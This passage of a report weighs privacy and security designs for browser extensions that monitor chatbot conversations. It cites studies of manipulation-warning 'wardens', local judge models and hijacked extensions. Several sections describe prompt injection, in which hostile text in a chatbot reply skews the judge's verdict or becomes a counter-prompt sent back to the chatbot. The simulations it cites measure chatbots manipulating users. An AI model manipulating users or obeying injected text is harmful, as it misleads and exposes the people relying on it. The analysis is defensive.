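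The researchers replied that they had taken precautions against collecting names, user ID numbers and friend lists, and that thousands of people had installed the extension willingly. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* also quotes the researchers' accusation that Facebook was "silencing" them because their work drew attention to problems. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* argues that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose ads were public and already in Facebook's archive.

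Clark had linked the ban to Facebook's privacy obligations under an FTC order. Within days, Levine, then acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not require the ban, and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged this (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). Levine added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

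A chatbot company could make the privacy argument more convincingly than Facebook did, because chats are private and often mention other people, whereas political ads are public. But the company would have the same conflict of interest, since the monitor checks its product for faults. Offering researchers its own data wouldn't remove that conflict, because the company would decide what to include.

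### Evidence from daily use

The BITE study in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* comes closest to testing an installed tool. Eight people kept its extension on their own computers for two weeks while they worked as usual. The extension asked them to reflect after a chatbot conversation and again after a related email. The study shows that people can use such a tool in everyday life, but eight people are far too few to show whether it protects anyone. Safety Nudges doesn't appear to have a published trial.

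Users will probably gain less at home than in the laboratory. Participants in a paid study have agreed to concentrate for half an hour, while a user at home may dismiss a notice to get on with a task. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of DISARM on 12 people, most rarely used the panel that listed every tactic, and some found it overwhelming. People who install a monitor may also already be warier of chatbots, and so benefit less from it.

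Some warnings could also be more valuable in daily use than in an experiment. Real decisions often have higher stakes, and some problems, such as growing reliance on a chatbot, take more than one session to appear.

A publisher could measure the benefit in a trial with users who agree to take part. The monitor would show warnings to a random half of them and none to the rest. But to learn whether the warnings led to better decisions, the researchers would need to know what people decided and how it turned out. That would probably mean collecting more private information than the monitor needs to work.

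## Which designs keep the benefit and expose less?

No single design protects users from all three of publisher misuse, takeovers and prompt injection. Local analysis does the most to prevent misuse, but an update can undo that protection. Limiting when a monitor can read a page, or when it updates, protects better against takeovers. If a monitor can only show warnings, a hijacked judge model can do much less harm. Developers can combine most of these designs.

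| Design | Publisher misuse | Takeover | Prompt injection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local analysis | Large reduction, since the publisher receives no text | Little help, because an update can add a relay | Can still change the verdict | Smaller judge, more work for the computer |
| Submission only on a click | Limits misuse to the chats the user submits | Large reduction if the extension has no ongoing access | Less hostile text reaches the judge | Misses problems the user doesn't notice |
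| Access to named chat sites only | Protects other websites, not chats | Same | Limits what a hijacked monitor could read | Works on fewer sites |
| User's own model account | Can remove the publisher's server | Gives the attacker a key to steal | No help | Setup and fees |
| Short retention | Fewer old chats to misuse, if the publisher keeps its promise | Protects old chats, not new ones | Less for a judge with memory to reveal | Mistakes are harder to investigate |
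| Published code, verifiable builds | Exposes a hidden relay, but not what a server does | Exposes altered code, if somebody checks | Little help | Work at every release |
| Delayed or pinned updates | Holds off later changes | Helps if others discover the attack quickly | No help | Fixes arrive late |
| Warnings without power to act | No help | Little help, because an update can add powers | Large reduction | Can't block anything for the user |

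### Checking claims of local analysis

Yar is a Chrome extension that checks replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for sycophancy. Its store listing, *Yar* (Reid, 2026), says it scores each reply on 23 language features and gives a rating out of ten. Reid promises that all analysis runs on the device and that Yar contacts a server only when the user submits feedback.

The evidence is consistent with this. The package is 109 kilobytes, too small to contain a language model. ExtensionAuditor, a site that examines extension packages, also lists 40 web addresses from the code on its *Yar* page. The first ten are five links to a software library and web standards, four links to research papers, and one address for adding pages to Notion, an online notes service. The Notion address fits the feedback feature. But a list of addresses can't show what an extension sends, so a recording of its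 traffic would be stronger evidence.

The feedback feature may also be insecure. Notion requires a secret token from any program that adds pages, so if Yar contacts Notion directly, the token has to be in the package, where anyone could find it. Depending on the permissions Reid gave the token, a stranger might be able to read other users' feedback.

BITE's claim to "on-device inference" is much less convincing. Its model was too large for most laptops, and participants installed only an extension, so the model probably ran on a machine the researchers controlled.

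If the model that sorted chats and emails by topic ran outside the browser, the emails participants opened in Gmail left their browsers along with their chats. The only matching step that *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* clearly places in the browser is a word comparison. The extension compared the words in an email with those in an earlier chat, and asked for a new rating if the shared words made up more than half of all the distinct words in the two texts.

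BITE handled browsing history more carefully. It kept site names, page titles and visit times in the browser, and asked permission before uploading the history from between a chat and a related email. However, the same model also summarized this browsing, and the paper leaves unclear whether it did so before or after the participant agreed. If it did so before, page titles may have reached the researchers' machine without permission.

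Self-hosting still has a privacy benefit, since it keeps another company out of the relay. BITE also lost little accuracy by self-hosting. On 200 test conversations, its model chose the right topic 77% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o mini and 81% for GPT-5.

Rescriber, an extension that highlights personal details in a prompt before the user sends it to ChatGPT, is the better example of a monitor that can run a language model on the user's own computer. In *Rescriber*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) had eight people install it on their own Macs with a compressed Llama model of 8 billion parameters. All eight got it working, and most were comfortable with its speed. But for interviews with 12 other people, the researchers ran the model on a rented Google server, so whether the tool keeps text on the user's computer depends on how it is set up.

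### Is a small judge good enough?

In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, manipulation fell from 34.7% with no warden to 10.8% with strong wardens and 13.5% with weak ones, so the weak wardens achieved about 89% of the strong wardens' reduction. If that held for real users, most people would give up little protection by choosing a local judge.

The result gives limited support for running a warden on a laptop, because only two of the seven weak wardens, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, would fit easily on an ordinary one. Two others had 24 and 35 billion parameters, and the remaining three were commercial models that run only on their companies' servers. The comparison of weak and strong wardens also measured only how often manipulators succeeded, so a weak warden could still raise more false alarms. The strongest evidence for local judges is Gemma's result, which was among the best even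 when the researchers took honest chatbots into account.

Studies of other judging tasks have had mixed results. *ListQA* (2026) used four judges to grade 9,045 answers to questions asking for lists of facts. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave nearly the same scores as one with 120 billion. But grading a list of facts is much easier than noticing that a financial adviser has a hidden motive.

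*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two small local judges gave very repeatable scores that matched human ratings only weakly. A monitor like that would seem reliable to users because it would make the same mistakes every time. Other small judges give verdicts that vary at random. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters because this variation is most pronounced at that size.

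*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with human raters more than one large judge did. A local monitor might also do better with several small judges than with one. Running them would expose no more text, but the user would wait longer for a verdict.

Sending chats to a more capable model may help very little with some tasks. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two commercial models sorted 5,000 replies into five categories related to sycophancy. GPT-4o mini was right 57.8% of the time and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The two models' ratings of how sycophantic each reply was had a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that a monitor that sees only the text should rate how sycophantic a reply is rather than identify the type of sycophancy.

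In Zhou and colleagues' test on 240 samples, Rescriber missed 37% of personal details when it used the local Llama model and 12% when it used GPT-4o. With either model, 94% of what it flagged was correct.

Newer specialized models may narrow this gap. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds and masks personal details. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each request, and can run on a laptop or in a browser, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*. AiNews reports that it scored 96% on a standard test, with a score that reflects both missed details and false alarms. Rescriber's figures come from a different test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Privacy Filter is weaker in languages other than English, and OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses.

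### Running the judge in a browser

Rescriber users have to install a separate program to run the model. A monitor would be easier to set up if the model ran inside the browser. This is now possible through WebGPU, which lets web software use the computer's graphics chip.

*GPU-Resident Speculative Decoding for In-Browser LLM Inference with WebGPU* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2026) timed models running in Chrome. On a laptop with a modest NVIDIA graphics card, a model with 0.5 billion parameters took an average of 0.9 seconds to answer a request about a web page, and one with 1.5 billion took 1.6 seconds. Both are fast enough for a monitor to show warnings. But many cheaper laptops have only an integrated graphics chip, and on one of these the smallest model slowed the page from 60 frames per second to 26.

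The researchers timed models of 3 billion parameters and above only on a powerful workstation, so these results don't show that a judge the size of Gemma 3 4B would run well in an ordinary laptop's browser. The downloads ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 gigabytes.

Models also lose accuracy when developers compress them to fit on a laptop. Song and colleagues compressed each model to about 4 bits per weight, and average accuracy on a math test fell from 60.0% to 52.3%. The smallest model dropped from 41.5% to 23.0%, while the largest, with 8 billion parameters, lost only 4.5 points. The wardens in the simulations ran on online services, which may have compressed them less, so the same models could do worse on a laptop.

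Long chats also need more memory. The software set aside memory for 2,560 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 1,900 English words. The 20-turn chat in the earlier example has 6,000 words, so it would need about three times as much, or between 0.2 and 2.1 gigabytes on top of the model itself. But a local monitor can reread the whole chat after every turn without exposing anything more.

Some browsers limit how much memory each tab can use. In *Llamas on the Web*, Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced peak memory use by 29–33% compared with earlier browser software, but their software processed prompts 21–51% more slowly than competing software. The slowdown matters more for a judge than for a chatbot, because a judge reads a long conversation and writes only a short verdict.

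### Sending less text, or sending it to fewer companies

If a local judge isn't good enough, a monitor can send only the chats a user chooses, as MonitrLLM does. Its users can also view and delete their submissions, and they have a random identifier instead of an account. The researchers told participants not to submit sensitive conversations, which is practical only when people choose each chat themselves.

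With a click-only monitor, people have to suspect a problem before they ask for a check. Most participants in the AI Watchdog experiment flagged none of the scripted manipulation, so this design would probably have helped few of them. It suits research and fact-checking better than protection against subtle manipulation.

A monitor could also mask personal details on the device before it relays a chat, so that a large judge model could check for manipulation without receiving names, addresses or passwords. What remains could still identify the user. For example, a colleague could recognize the user from a chat about whether to tell a small employer about epilepsy, even with every name removed.

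Users with their own model account can avoid the publisher's server if the extension contacts the model service directly. They can also choose a judge from the company that runs the chatbot. For example, if someone checks ChatGPT conversations with an OpenAI model, no new company receives the text. That judge may be lenient, though. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence that models favor their own writing and, more generally, text that is familiar to them.

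Short retention limits how much one breach can expose. If someone uses a monitor steadily for a year and the publisher deletes chats after 30 days, a thief who copies the server once gets about a twelfth of the year's text. Outsiders can't verify the deletion, and a publisher can make promises only about its own servers. The publisher of Caveat, an extension that sends text to Anthropic's models, tells users that Anthropic doesn't train on this content but adds, "We have no control over Anthropic's policy".

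### Why local analysis does not stop a takeover

If an attacker took over Yar, the next update could start relaying chats without asking for a new permission. Yar's earlier local analysis would protect only the chats it had read before the update.

Signed updates can still be malicious. Crater is an extension that scans web pages for trackers and AI tools. Its developer promises that nothing leaves the device and that Google signs and delivers the updates, but the malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension also came through Google's store.

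Host permissions limit which sites a compromised extension can expose. ChatShield, which looks for secrets in prompts, can access only four chat sites, according to ChromeBoard's *ChatShield* page. Guardian, which looks for emotional manipulation, reads the text of the web pages a user visits, according to its June 2026 privacy policy. The developers of both promise local analysis. An attacker who took over ChatShield could read chats, while one who took over Guardian might also be able to read email and bank pages.

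A click-only monitor can limit exposure further by using Chrome's temporary activeTab permission. A hijacked version could read a page when the user clicked the icon, but to read chats continuously it would need a new permission, and Chrome would disable it until the user agreed. This is the only design here that makes Chrome warn the user before an attacker can read every chat.

Delaying updates works against attacks that others discover quickly. A two-day delay would have kept out Cyberhaven's malicious version, which was active for about 25 hours. It wouldn't have helped with The Great Suspender, because Google took about four months to disable the malicious version. A delay also depends on other people installing the update first and noticing a problem, which is unlikely for a monitor with a few dozen users.

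Employers can pin Chrome extensions to a specific version, but individuals have fewer options. Firefox lets people turn off automatic updates for each extension. In Chrome, a confident user can load a copy of the published code by hand, and that copy won't update itself. Either way, the user misses security fixes, and the monitor may stop working when a chatbot company redesigns its page.

Publishing an extension's code lets outsiders look for a hidden relay. The Firefox extension *MindShield*, by Frog1230, for example, links to its code on GitHub. But users also need to know that the package in the store was built from that code. With a verifiable build, the developer publishes the exact build tools and steps so that anyone can rebuild the package and compare it with the store's copy. No AI monitor appears to advertise a verifiable build yet.

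Verifiable builds suit local monitors best because all of their code is in the package. If a monitor relays text to a server, comparing the package with its source code doesn't show what the server does. Somebody also has to repeat the comparison for every version before users install it, so the method works best with delayed updates.

### Warnings without power to act

A hijacked judge can do little harm through a monitor that displays only notices the publisher wrote in advance, as the landlord's email showed. But in the warden simulations, fixed notices worked much less well than explanations, so the safest output may lose much of the benefit.

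A reasonable compromise is to let the judge write two or three sentences, which the extension displays as plain text without images or working links. This prevents words from a chat from leaking when an image loads. An attacker could still make the judge recommend a fake phone number, so the notice should remind users that the judge can be wrong.

Developers should be just as careful with suggested replies. Yar offers counter-prompts that users can paste into the chat with a click. This is fairly safe in a tool without a language model. If a judge model wrote the counter-prompts, hostile text in one of the chatbot's replies could become an instruction that the user sends back to the chatbot. That would be especially risky if the chatbot had access to the user's email or files.

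### What employers can do

The law firm Mishcon de Reya advises companies to block all extensions except those on an approved list. Its *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) cites the same recommendation in the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used set of security practices.

A list of approved extensions would have kept the two malicious AI sidebars off work computers, unless someone had approved them. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cyberhaven, whose customers had chosen its extension for security. Employers should therefore also pin approved monitors to a tested version and check what each new version sends before allowing it.

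Mishcon de Reya also recommends business accounts such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which come with contractual promises about data. These promises bind the chatbot company but don't cover an extension that copies the conversation from the employee's screen.

### What individual users can do

Separate browser profiles are probably the most useful free measure for individuals. An extension installed in one profile can't read pages open in another. Someone could keep a profile for chatbots with only the monitor installed, so that a VPN or ad-blocking extension in their main profile can't read the chats. They could ask their most sensitive questions in a third profile with no extensions.

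This protection is weaker if the user signs in to the same chatbot account in every profile. The sensitive chat will appear in the monitored profile's chat history, and the monitor may copy its title, or the whole chat if the user opens it there. A second account or the chatbot's temporary mode avoids this. Chrome's Incognito windows are a quicker alternative, because extensions don't run in them unless the user has allowed it.

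Some extensions check other extensions for risk. According to its Chrome Web Store page, *AI Chat Shield* gives each installed extension a risk score from 0 to 100 and can disable or remove it. The score depends mainly on permissions, and all chat monitors need access to chatbot sites, so a legitimate monitor could get a similar score to one that harvests chats.

The launch post for *AI Chat Shield* on Product Hunt promised monitoring of extensions' "real-time behavior". According to the store description, the tool logs events such as installations and removals but analyzes only permissions and other information about extensions. Chrome generally doesn't let one extension inspect another's background traffic, so such a tool would have trouble catching a relay. The publisher of *AI Protect*, a similar extension, acknowledges on its Chrome Web Store page that the tool's risk indicators are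 based on declared permissions and don't prove anything about an extension's behavior.

AI Protect can also pause other extensions before the user opens a chatbot, which prevents them from reading the chat. But any tool that can switch off other extensions is itself powerful, and AI Chat Shield's publisher counts "extension management" among the risks it looks for. An attacker who took over such a tool could turn off the user's security extensions or AI monitor. Chrome's built-in extensions page shows which sites each extension can access and lets users turn extensions off, so most users can pause them without trusting another publisher.
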